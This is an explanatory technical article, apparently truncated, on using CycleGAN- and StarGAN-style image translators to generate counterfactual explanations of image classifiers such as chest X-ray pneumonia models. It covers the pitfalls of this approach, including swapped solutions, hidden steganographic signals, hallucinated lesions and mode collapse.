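# Image-to-image translation GANs as counterfactual explanations of image classifiers

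## What a counterfactual image is meant to explain

An image-to-image translation GAN (generative adversarial network) is a neural network that learns to turn one kind of picture into a similar picture of another kind. For example, it might turn a chest X-ray of healthy lungs into an X-ray of the same chest with pneumonia. CycleGAN and StarGAN are two well-known designs. Since about 2020, researchers have used these GANs to explain the decisions of a separate network, an image classifier. They translate an image, check that the classifier now puts it in the other class, and propose the difference between the two versions as an explanation of the decision.

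An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the decision. The scores usually lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people often read them as probabilities. A pneumonia classifier, for example, might return 0.93 for "pneumonia" and 0.07 for "healthy". Let f be the trained classifier whose decisions someone wants explained. Training adjusts f's internal weights until its scores fit the labels on a large set of example images, so nobody writes down the rules it follows. The weights are just numbers, and they are hard to interpret even in a toy network. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) trains a network to predict law students' grades from three inputs, and that network has 941 weights, while large image classifiers have millions.

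### Heatmaps

The most common explanation of an image classifier's decision is a heatmap, also known as a saliency map or attribution map. It assigns every pixel an importance value and displays the values as colours over the image. One simple method measures how sensitive the class score is to a small change in each pixel. Others hide parts of the image and measure how the score changes, or trace the score backwards through the layers of the network.

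A heatmap shows where the evidence lies but not what about that place matters, which for some kinds of evidence is most of the question. Pneumonia appears on an X-ray mainly as opacity, a cloudy whitening of the lung. A heatmap for a pneumonia decision will highlight part of the lung without showing whether f responded to the cloudy texture, the brightness or the edge of a rib. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) chose pneumonia as their test case in *GANterfactual* for this reason. *Explaining in Style* (2021) describes the same problem with size and colour, where a heatmap can mark the area to change without showing how to change it.

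Some evidence isn't located in any particular part of an image. If the images of one class are slightly darker overall, f can separate the classes by average brightness, and there is no reason to highlight one region over another. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) already gave this warning about image statistics. Heatmaps may also steer people away from such features. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heatmaps more often named parts such as legs, tail and outline as important to the classifier, while those without heatmaps more often named colour and background.

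Recent evidence also suggests that heatmaps do little to help catch a classifier's mistakes. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, examined 303,768 decisions from each of two chest X-ray classifiers, at the hospital that supplied the training images and at two others. They built an error detector from the classifier's own confidence, then added a measure of how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the relevant part of the chest. This never improved the detector by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The heatmaps also fell on the finding at most 57.5% of the time, against 88.8% for radiologists. That comparison is harder to interpret, because a heatmap that misses the diseased area may accurately show that the classifier uses something else.

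### A nearby input with a different decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell define it as a statement that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. In their standard example, a bank's system rejects a loan applicant who earns £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant on £45,000. Many such statements are true of any one decision, and the ideal one changes the values as little as possible.

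The idea comes from philosophy. As Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, recounts, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis held that "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Lewis admitted that closeness between worlds was the weak spot of the theory. In machine learning the worlds become inputs, and closeness becomes a distance function that somebody has to choose. Wachter and colleagues search for the counterfactual x′ of an input x by solving

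$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

where y′ is the score they want and d(x, x′) is the distance between the original and the changed input. The squared term penalises a candidate whose score misses the target, and d penalises a candidate that has moved far from x. The number λ sets the price of missing the target. In practice one solves the problem, raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough. The weights of f stay fixed throughout; only the input moves.

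The choice of distance d can change the explanation. In the law-school example, the network predicted a student's grade from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, and the search looked for input changes that would bring the prediction to the average for all students. At first the search returned fractional values for race, which the data code as 0 or 1, so Wachter and colleagues restricted race to those two codes. For a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, ordinary squared distance then gave a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. A distance that scales each variable by its typical spread, and favours changing few variables, left the same student's grade average at 3.1 and lowered the exam score to 34. For another student, squared distance gave a grade average of −1.6, which satisfies the formula but which no student could have.

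In this literature, "counterfactual" has the narrow sense of a changed input to a model, with no claim about causes in the world. Wachter and colleagues compare f to a person who trusts someone for being a Capricorn. It may be true that this person would not have trusted a Gemini, but that shows only what the person believes, not whether anyone is honest. Similarly, a counterfactual X-ray shows how f would score a different picture. It does not predict how this patient's lungs would look in illness or identify a cause of disease. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) separates auditing a model from simulating a disease on the same grounds. If a small change with no medical meaning switches f's output from "healthy" to "diseased", an auditor wants to see that change.

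### Why a search over raw pixels fails

A counterfactual image is a changed version of a real image that f assigns to another class. The obvious way to make one is to treat the pixels as the variables in the formula and solve. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues did nearly this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), four years before Wachter and colleagues wrote, though not for the purpose of explanation. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen label. They succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied, and the changes were almost invisible. A leading object classifier of the time labelled every altered image in one set an ostrich. The average distortion, over 64 examples, was about 0.0065.

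Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. It is small, often invisible to people, and changes the output of f without giving the image the features of the target class. Random noise is much less effective at causing errors. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the network still classified about half correctly. It classified none of the adversarial digits correctly, though these looked fine.

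*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple account of why this happens. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of pixel values. If each value moves slightly, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every change raises the score. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains about 200,000 values. If each moves by a thousandth of its range, the total effect on the score equals that of moving one value of average weight through 200 times its full range, yet no single pixel visibly changes. Real networks are not weighted sums, and Freiesleben describes a continuing dispute over whether this account is right. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that in convolutional networks (the standard type for images) with random weights, a single small step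 along the gradient flips the decision with probability at least 0.95, under mild assumptions about the architecture. These networks are untrained, so flawed training data cannot be the only cause.

Wachter and colleagues knew of the overlap and described the adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". They attributed its failure to explain to poorly chosen distances and to adversarial images lying slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, disagree. Changing a single pixel is about as sparse as a change can be, and it is often enough to fool a classifier. People have also printed adversarial images and fooled classifiers with photographs of the prints, so it is odd to call such images impossible. Browne and Swift think the problem is the variables. A change in income explains a loan decision because income means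 something to the applicant, while the brightness of a single pixel means nothing to anyone.

Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals differently. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may truly belong to the other class. A counterfactual must also be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example may lie somewhat further away. Both positions are compatible with what Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019, that adversarial perturbations exploit patterns that do predict the label but that people cannot see. If they are right, an adversarial perturbation is an accurate explanation of f that people cannot understand.

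An explanation for people needs changes that people can recognise. Stricter penalties on pixel changes will not produce them. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) point out in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that a rule allowing only a few pixels to change would exclude a change of lighting, which alters every pixel. The usual remedy is to use a generative model, a network that has learned from many examples what realistic images look like, and to accept only changes it can produce.

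*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN, the generative model that matters most for this subject. It consists of two networks, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that outputs the probability that an image is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator's weights to better separate real images in the training set from generated ones and adjusting the generator's weights so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. In theory, if both networks have enough capacity, training ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. The original generator takes random numbers as input, whereas the generators in CycleGAN, StarGAN and their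 variants take an image. A generator of this second kind, trained to turn images of one class into images of another, is a translator.

Diffusion models, which form an image by removing noise in many steps, have overtaken GANs in image quality. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, passed adversarial attacks through a diffusion model to turn noise into recognisable edits. But realism alone does not make a good explanation. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, observe that f can behave erratically even among realistic images, so a convincing picture may flip the decision through a local quirk that gives little information about how f works in general. They care more about whether an image correctly shows what f uses than about how good it looks.

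### Class differences and reliance

An explanation made with a generative model also reflects what that model learned from its training images. Kelly and colleagues worry that one black box is now being used to explain another. Two questions therefore need separate answers: how images of class A differ from images of class B, and which of those differences f uses.

Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that stamps a letter in the corner of the film. Pneumonia images from this hospital will tend to show cloudy lungs and a letter. Both are class differences, which are features whose frequency or appearance differs between the images of two classes, whether or not the classifier f uses them. The letter is also a shortcut, because it predicts the label for reasons unrelated to the lungs. We say that f relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes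 the output of f. The hospital's classifier might rely on the cloudiness, the letter or both.

A translator trained on the labelled images without access to f will tend to add the clouds and the letter together, since a discriminator that has seen real pneumonia images can detect a fake by its missing letter. The classifier labels the translated image as pneumonia, which is consistent with all three possibilities. Finding out which is true requires adding the letter to a healthy X-ray without changing the lungs, then running f again. Even without shortcuts, the translator may change features that f does not use. Mertes and colleagues note that f may ignore some features that properly belong to a class, for instance because other features make them redundant. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats translated pairs as pictures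 of "data-intrinsic class differences" and adds a separate step to find the features that f uses.

The original search of Wachter and colleagues gives some protection against this confusion. When their counterfactual changes a student's race, that is evidence that the prediction depends on race, because the search minimizes distance and a change with no effect on the score would only have added to it. But a feature left unchanged may still matter. Their counterfactuals changed the race of Black students but not of white students, although the same network scored both groups. A translator trained without access to f is not penalized for changes that make no difference to f, so it may alter features that f has never used.

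## How CycleGAN and StarGAN translate images, and what their training leaves undetermined

A network would learn to add pneumonia to a healthy X-ray most easily from pairs of images showing the same chest in the same position, with and without the disease, but such pairs hardly exist. A hospital has one set of healthy X-rays and another set of pneumonia X-rays, mostly from different people. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, whose training requires only the images and which set each one belongs to.

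### CycleGAN

CycleGAN trains four networks together, without using the classifier f. Let A be the healthy class and B the pneumonia class. Translator G turns images of class A into images of class B, and translator H does the reverse. Discriminator D_B scores how closely an image resembles real images of class B, and D_A does the same for class A.

The adversarial loss for G and D_B is the one from the original GAN:

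$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(G,D_B)=\mathbb{E}_{b}\bigl[\log D_B(b)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{a}\bigl[\log\bigl(1-D_B(G(a))\bigr)\bigr]$$

E is the average over real images b of class B in the first term and over real images a of class A in the second. Training adjusts D_B to raise the loss and G to lower it. H and D_A have a corresponding loss. Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which made training more stable, so G minimises the average of (D_B(G(a)) − 1)².

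This loss concerns the whole set of translated images and not the link between any one of them and its source. If G turned each healthy X-ray into a convincing pneumonia X-ray of some other patient, the loss would be just as low. The cycle-consistency loss therefore penalises a round trip that fails to return to its starting point:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G,H)=\mathbb{E}_{a}\,\|H(G(a))-a\|_1+\mathbb{E}_{b}\,\|G(H(b))-b\|_1$$

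The double bars with subscript 1 denote the sum of absolute pixel differences. A third term, the identity loss, is optional. It gives each translator an image that already belongs to the target class and penalises any change:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}(G,H)=\mathbb{E}_{b}\,\|G(b)-b\|_1+\mathbb{E}_{a}\,\|H(a)-a\|_1$$

Zhu and colleagues added the identity loss when they translated Monet's paintings into photographs, because without it the translator often turned daytime scenes into sunsets. The full objective is the sum of the two adversarial losses, the cycle loss with weight 10 and, when used, the identity loss with weight 5.

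In one training step, with made-up numbers, G receives a healthy X-ray a and returns G(a), an attempt at the same chest with pneumonia. D_B gives this image a score of 0.3, where 1 means real, so the squared adversarial error is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. H then translates G(a) back. If the result differs from a by 0.04 per pixel on average, the cycle loss adds 10 × 0.04 = 0.4. Finally, G receives a real pneumonia X-ray and alters it by 0.02 per pixel, which adds 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. The total is 0.99. The training algorithm calculates how each weight in G and H affected that total and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. The same losses are computed in the opposite direction, starting from a pneumonia image. The algorithm then updates the discriminators using real images and a store of 50 earlier translations. Zhu and colleagues repeated this for 200 passes through the training images.

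The design of the translators also favours small changes. Two layers shrink a 256 by 256 image to a 64 by 64 grid with 256 numbers at each point, nine residual blocks process the grid, and two more layers enlarge it again. Each residual block adds its input to the output of its own layers, so those layers need to compute only a correction. The grid holds about a million numbers and the colour image roughly 200,000, so there is ample room to preserve every pixel. The translator can therefore leave ribs and background nearly unchanged, which is a simple way to keep the cycle loss low. Some variants use a U-Net, whose skip connections link early layers directly to late ones, so fine detail can bypass the middle layers. These designs make copying easy, but no term in the objective requires it.

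Each discriminator output depends only on a patch of 70 by 70 pixels, so the discriminators are better suited to checking texture than to checking whether the parts of a large image fit together.

### StarGAN

A CycleGAN translates between two classes, while *StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) uses a single translator for any number of classes. The translator takes an image x and a target label c, supplied as extra image channels, each with the same value at every pixel, and returns G(x, c). The discriminator outputs an estimate of whether an image is real and, through a second output D_cls, a probability for each class.

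The class output brings in two new losses. On a real image with label c′, the discriminator minimises −log D_cls(c′|x), so it learns to classify. On a translated image, the translator minimises −log D_cls(c|G(x, c)). If D_cls assigns the target class a probability of 0.1, this loss is 2.3; at 0.9 it is 0.1. A reconstruction loss does the work of the cycle loss, with the same network running in both directions:

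$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,c,c'}\,\|x-G(G(x,c),c')\|_1$$

The translator's objective is the sum of the adversarial loss, the class loss with weight 1 and the reconstruction loss with weight 10. D_cls is a separate classifier from f. It learns from the labelled images alongside the translator and may rely on different features than f does. StarGAN is therefore as independent of f as CycleGAN is, unless someone adds a classifier loss computed from f.

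The number of networks CycleGAN needs grows quickly with the number of classes. Six classes form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, which would take 15 CycleGANs with 30 translators and 30 discriminators in total. StarGAN needs one translator and one discriminator. If the classes are equally large, each CycleGAN also trains on only a third of the images, while StarGAN trains on all of them. Choi and colleagues suggest that training on all the classes together is one reason their translated faces looked better than those of the two-class networks.

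StarGAN still produces only one translation per image and target class, although pneumonia can appear in many places and degrees. *StarGAN v2* (Choi, Uh and colleagues, 2019) replaces the label with a style code, a list of numbers that describes one possible appearance of the target class. A mapping network produces these codes from random numbers, and a style encoder extracts them from a reference image. Two more losses train the translator to use the code. One requires the encoder to recover the code from the translated image, and the other rewards the translator for producing visibly different images from different codes.

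On photographs of celebrities, the changes reduced the Fréchet inception distance from 98.4 for the original StarGAN to 13.7. This distance measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. Not all of the reduction is an improvement, because Choi and colleagues attribute the largest single drop, from 80.5 to 32.3, simply to the larger number of samples that came with producing several outputs per image instead of one.

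Style codes let a user generate ten counterfactual images of one chest and check whether f responds to all of them. But "style" covers everything that varies within a class. When the two classes were men and women, it included hairstyle, beard and makeup. StarGAN v2 also uses the original image's style code when translating back, so the translated image no longer has to preserve the original's style for the reconstruction to succeed. A counterfactual from StarGAN v2 may therefore change much that is unrelated to the difference between the classes.

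### Many translators with the same loss

Suppose the healthy set contains two X-rays, one of a narrow chest and one of a broad chest, and the pneumonia set also contains one of each. The intended translator adds pneumonia and keeps the width. Another translator could add pneumonia but swap the widths, mapping the narrow healthy chest to the broad chest with pneumonia and the broad healthy chest to the narrow one.

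| Input to G | Intended translator | Swapped translator |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, healthy | Narrow, pneumonia | Broad, pneumonia |
| Broad, healthy | Broad, pneumonia | Narrow, pneumonia |
| Narrow, pneumonia | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Broad, pneumonia | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Both translators produce the same two pneumonia images, so the adversarial loss is the same. If H reverses the swap, every round trip returns the original image and the cycle loss is zero. G leaves real pneumonia images unchanged, and H can do the same for healthy images, which makes the identity loss zero too. StarGAN's class loss is also the same for both translators, since all outputs show pneumonia, and so is the flip rate, the share of translated images that f assigns to the target class. Yet the swapped translator yields a difference map full of chest outlines, even though chest width doesn't distinguish the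 classes here, because both sets contain the same mix of widths.

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved the general result. Let φ be any reshuffling of class A that leaves the overall distribution of images as it was. If G and H reach zero loss on the adversarial and cycle terms, then so do the translator that applies φ before G and the reverse translator that undoes φ after H, because

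$$\varphi^{-1}\bigl(H(G(\varphi(a)))\bigr)=\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(a))=a$$

They also proved the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such reshuffling. So there are as many perfect solutions as symmetries in the data. With ten equally common images in each class, there are 10!, or 3,628,800, perfect solutions.

Real images vary continuously, but this doesn't rule out reshuffling. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, proved that a continuous reshuffling exists whenever the images fill a region without holes and their probability density is continuous and nowhere zero. Their simplest case is a normal distribution. If images differed only in brightness, normally distributed around 100, reflecting every value about the mean would turn 110 into 90 and 90 into 110 but leave the distribution unchanged.

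To test whether training finds the bad solutions that have been proven to exist, Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits, with both sets drawn from the same collection. The obvious solution is to leave every image unchanged, but the network learned to permute the digits, for instance turning 2 into 6 and 6 into 2. Its translators had no skip connections from early to late layers, and Moriakov and colleagues suspect that architecture usually does more than the loss to prevent such swaps. Similarly, in the original CycleGAN experiments, the network sometimes swapped the tree and building labels when it turned street photographs into maps of labelled objects.

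The identity loss gives partial protection. Moriakov and colleagues trained translators between two types of brain MRI and then flipped the outputs left to right, which makes them wrong for the patient but still plausible as brains. Without an identity term, flipping raised the loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, although agreement with the true scans fell sharply. With an identity term of weight 10, it raised the loss from 0.46 to 2.31. The term thus penalised the wrong solution much more heavily, but it barely improved the accuracy of the unflipped translations, and larger weights did not reliably help. Their term penalises the distance between an image and its own translation, which discourages swaps directly. The original term of Zhu and colleagues constrains each translator only on images of its target class, and the swapped translator in the table behaves perfectly on those images.

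Later work has looked for conditions that leave only one solution. Shrestha and Fu match subgroups as well as whole sets. In the chest example, one discriminator would compare only narrow chests and another only broad ones, and the swapped translator would fail both comparisons. This requires labeling every image for some trait that translation should preserve. *Multi-domain image generation and translation with identifiability guarantees* instead requires a specific kind of minimal change between the sets, which resembles the distance penalty in a counterfactual search. Replacing the GAN does not solve the problem by itself. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (Shrestha and Fu, 2025) shows portraits that became cartoons of unrelated people with both CycleGAN and flow matching, a newer method that gradually moves images from one distribution to another.

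Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) give the lightest requirement so far in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*. They prove that one correctly matched pair is enough to determine the translation if each input pixel affects only a limited set of output pixels, in a pattern that tells the inputs apart. When they tested the method on rotating handwritten digits by 90 degrees, the root-mean-square pixel error was 0.60 for CycleGAN, 0.66 for StarGAN v2, 0.35 for subgroup matching with digit labels and 0.20 for the new method with a single pair. Turning outlines of shoes into rotated photographs took ten pairs.

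These tests are harder than most counterfactual tasks. A 90-degree rotation makes copying pixels useless, whereas images of a healthy chest and the same chest with pneumonia share nearly all their layout. But the theory assumes that each source image has exactly one correct counterpart, and a healthy chest could develop pneumonia in many ways. Even one true pair is hard to obtain, because both images must show the same patient with only the disease changed.

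A user can look for swaps by measuring traits that should stay the same, such as chest width, sex or left–right orientation, before and after translation. For a categorical trait, a table of its values before and after translation reveals a systematic exchange, as it did with the digits. A user can also train the translator several times from different random starting weights. If the runs change different things in the same X-ray, the losses do not determine what should change. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, since they all share the same architecture and may reach the same wrong solution.

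### Information hidden in the translated image

The cycle loss requires each generator to recover the original image from the other's translation alone. This is difficult when one class contains more detail than the other. After H removes the opacity from a pneumonia X-ray, G must restore the same opacity in the same place, but the healthy-looking lung has no visible trace of where it was.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, showed how CycleGAN can reconstruct details that are not visible in the translated image. They trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey in the translated map, yet the translation back into a photograph restored every dot. The translator had stored the pattern in the map as a faint, fine-grained signal. Zhu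 and colleagues had noticed close reconstructions on the same task, even though photographs contain far more detail than maps. A good reconstruction therefore does not show that the translated image visibly preserves the original.

Boosting local contrast exposed the signal as texture in areas of the map that looked blank. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of about three brightness levels out of 256 ruined the reconstruction, and so did saving the map as a JPEG. Noise that varies slowly from pixel to pixel did much less damage. The information therefore sits mainly in fine detail, not in the visible streets.

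Chu and colleagues also added a single tree to a grass field in the photograph, and the translated map changed far beyond the tree's location. One possible contributor is instance normalisation, a step in CycleGAN's layers that rescales values using their average and spread over the whole image. Shrestha and colleagues removed it from their own translator because it links all locations. Whatever the cause, a difference map may contain faint changes in places that have no bearing on the class.

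The stored signal resembles an adversarial perturbation. Chu and colleagues showed that a barely visible change to almost any map could make the reverse translator produce a photograph of their choice, and that the change needed became smaller as training continued. They tested the reverse translator and not a separate classifier, so their experiment doesn't show whether the signal would also affect f. It could, and f would then change its decision because of something that readers of the difference map can't see.

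A simple check is to add slight noise to the counterfactual image, or save it as a JPEG, and run f again. If the decision returns to the original class while the picture looks the same, the flip depended on faint detail and the visible changes do not explain it. One should also apply the same treatment to the original image, in case f is simply sensitive to noise. To test whether the counterfactual stores hidden information about the original, one can add the noise before translating it back and see whether the reconstruction becomes much worse.

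### Lesions that appear or disappear

Missing tumours can reveal that an image is a translation, just as the missing letter did on the X-rays. If tumours are common in the target set and rare among the translations, training pushes the translator to add them. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) demonstrated the effect in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* by translating brain scans from one MRI type (FLAIR) to another (T1-weighted). Both types show the same brain with different contrast, so a correct translation keeps every tumour and adds none.

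The dataset contained 1,700 synthetic image slices, half of them with tumours. Cohen and colleagues trained eleven CycleGANs to translate FLAIR images into T1 images. Half of the FLAIR training images showed tumours in every case, while the share of T1 training images with tumours varied from 0% to 100%. The researchers then translated 300 unseen slices and had a separate classifier judge whether each output showed a tumour. The more tumours the T1 training set contained, the more the classifier found in the translations. CycleGAN removed tumours from patients' images when none of the T1 training images showed one, and added tumours to images of healthy brains when all of them did.

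The classifier was right only 80% of the time, so its label for a single image is weak evidence, but the trend holds across all eleven networks. For comparison, Cohen and colleagues trained networks on matched pairs of scans. A network trained only to minimise pixel error was the most stable and failed mainly when its training images contained no tumours. The comparison favours the paired networks because their two training sets always had equal shares of tumours.

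A translator between "healthy" and "tumour" images is supposed to add and remove tumours. The danger for counterfactual images is that it also changes other features that are more common in one set than the other. If 5% of healthy X-rays and 20% of pneumonia X-rays show an enlarged heart, a translator that matches the pneumonia set must enlarge the hearts of about 15 in every 100 healthy patients. The cycle loss does little to prevent this, because the translated image can contain a faint signal marking which hearts to shrink again.

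Detection starts with comparing the two training sets, because any finding that is more common in one of them is a candidate. A radiologist, or a detector trained separately from f, can then look for that finding in unseen images and their translations. Measuring the finding's size is safer than a yes-or-no count, which may miss gradual changes. In some examples from Cohen and colleagues, the classifier gave the correct answer for every version of a scan, even though the tumour visibly grew from one version to the next as the share of tumours in the training set rose.

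### Collapse and changes of shape

Mode collapse occurs when a translator gives nearly the same output for many different inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial training without a cycle loss often causes this. In their test on street scenes, a network trained with only the adversarial loss produced the same label map for every photograph, yet it labelled 53% of pixels correctly, compared with 58% for the full CycleGAN. Street scenes are similar enough that one fixed label map can score well, so an average over pixels can hide a complete failure. Adding a cycle loss in only one direction didn't prevent mode collapse.

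In a counterfactual method, partial collapse is more likely to go unnoticed. A translator might add the same cloudy patch to the lower left lung of every patient. Each image would look reasonable on its own, and f might classify all of them as pneumonia, so the flip rate would be perfect. Averaging the difference maps of many patients can reveal the problem. A sharp patch in the average suggests that the translator makes the same change to every image, unless pneumonia tends to occur in that spot. The average of real pneumonia images will show whether it does.

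Diversity scores can also help. The usual one is LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images using the internal features of a trained network. When Choi and colleagues tested StarGAN v2 on animal faces with reference images as guides, two older translators collapsed and scored 0.199 and 0.156, against 0.432 for StarGAN v2. But someone still has to look at the images, because visual defects may inflate the score. In a related test without reference images, two older translators scored higher than StarGAN v2, and Choi and colleagues suspect that such defects were the reason.

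Changes of shape cause the opposite problem, in which the translator changes too little. CycleGAN handled colour and texture well, turning horses into zebras and apples into oranges. When Zhu and colleagues trained it to turn dogs into cats, it made only minimal changes. They suggest that this may be because they chose the architecture for changes of appearance. If so, the architecture that preserves a patient's ribs also makes it hard to enlarge the heart. StarGAN v2 turns cats into convincing dogs, so unpaired training does not rule out changes of shape, but it does this with a translator that is freer to alter everything else.

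A low flip rate can be a sign that the translator has missed a class difference, but a high flip rate doesn't rule this out. If f relies on both heart size and lung texture, changing the texture alone may flip the decision, and size will then appear irrelevant in the difference map. Measuring the shape directly can reveal this problem. If hearts in the real target class are 15% wider on average than in the source class and translated hearts are only 2% wider, the translator has missed most of that difference, and its images cannot be used to judge whether f relies on heart width.

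## Connecting the translation to the classifier

Neither CycleGAN nor StarGAN uses the classifier f, so explaining a decision of f requires adding f to the method. Some researchers run f on finished translations, and others use its scores to train the translator. A few present translations as explanations without using f.

### Translation with no classifier

Zia, Nisar and Murtaza (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks*, left the classifier out on purpose. A classifier needs only enough evidence to separate the classes, so an explanation of its decision may mark one part of a tumour and skip the rest. Zia and colleagues wanted the whole tumour. Their network, CX-GAN, is a CycleGAN in which one translator outputs a map M(x) instead of a finished image. Adding the map to the abnormal image x gives its normal counterpart:

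$$x_{\text{normal}} = x + M(x)$$

They call this map a counterfactual explanation and score it against outlines of the diseased area. The score is the area the map and outline share, divided by the total area they cover together. CX-GAN scored 91.4% on brain tumours and 74.7% on tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, scored 54.7% and 32.3%.

Such a map can show a doctor where a scan differs from normal, and the model that produces it can be trained without hand-drawn outlines. The map cannot explain a classifier's decision, because it would be the same for every classifier. If one classifier recognised tumours by their bright rim and another by a scanner's marking, both would get the same map. The comparison with Grad-CAM is also unfair, since a Grad-CAM heatmap should mark only what its classifier uses.

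The map may also include changes unrelated to the disease. With the tumour masked out, the structural similarity between the brain scans and their translations was 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. The translator therefore altered the images outside the tumour too, although Zia and colleagues take the score as a sign that it preserves structure.

### Checking the translations afterwards

The simplest way to involve f is to run it on the translated images. Eckstein and colleagues train an independent CycleGAN for each pair of classes, translate every image, and keep an image and its translation only if f gives the translation a score of at least 0.8 for the target class. They expect most of the remaining differences between the two images to affect f's output, partly because their translator can easily copy whatever does not need to change.

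The threshold guarantees that the changes together are enough to alter f's decision, but it doesn't show which of them f uses. This is the same problem as with the hospital's letter.

Discarding the failures can also hide the classifier's mistakes. A rejected translation may be a bad image, or it may be a convincing picture of pneumonia that f misclassifies, which is what an auditor would most like to see. If f accepts 40 translations out of 100, the explanations describe only the 40 decisions that this translator could flip. Reports should therefore give the number of rejected images alongside the examples. In *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) also used an independent CycleGAN, on photographs of the retina, but they scored a random sample of translations and discarded none.

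### Training the translator with f

A classifier loss penalises the translator during training whenever f does not assign the translator's output to the target class. *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhao, 2020) adds this loss to StarGAN and applies the method to handwritten digits, letters and Chinese characters. The method worked less well on photographs of birds.

GANterfactual, the CycleGAN version by Mertes and colleagues, is the clearest test of what the extra term does. As before, G translates healthy X-rays a, and H translates pneumonia X-rays b. The classifier returns two scores, f(x) = (p_A, p_B), for healthy and pneumonia. The classifier loss is the squared distance between these scores and complete certainty in the target class:

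$$\mathcal{L}_{f}(G,H)=\mathbb{E}_{a}\,\|f(G(a))-(0,1)\|_2^2+\mathbb{E}_{b}\,\|f(H(b))-(1,0)\|_2^2$$

The full objective adds it to the terms that CycleGAN already has:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(G,D_B)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(H,D_A)+10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}+1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}+1\,\mathcal{L}_{f}$$

If f scores a translated X-ray (0.7, 0.3), the loss is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98. If the scores change to (0.1, 0.9), the loss falls to 0.02. Training propagates this error back through f to each pixel of the translated image, and from there to the weights of G, while the weights of f stay fixed. Training G this way therefore requires the gradients of f, whereas checking the translated images with f after training requires only its scores.

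Mertes and colleagues note that the targets could lie closer to the decision boundary, such as at (0.49, 0.51). They chose targets of full certainty because they wanted changes that people without medical training could see, and they concede that experts might find the results exaggerated. This choice also affects the difference map, since some of the changes may only increase f's confidence after its decision has flipped.

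*Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Kumar, 2023) uses a similar arrangement with two classifiers, one trained in the usual way and one trained to do well on every subgroup of patients. Each classifier supervises the training of its own translators, so differences between the classifiers can lead to different images, which would not happen with an independent translator. Some of the difference between the images may still come from chance in training.

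Bischof, Scheidegger and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers*, merge the classifier and discriminator into one network that sorts real images into their classes and labels generated ones as fake. The method cannot explain an existing classifier, because the network it explains must be trained as part of the GAN.

### The test on chest X-rays

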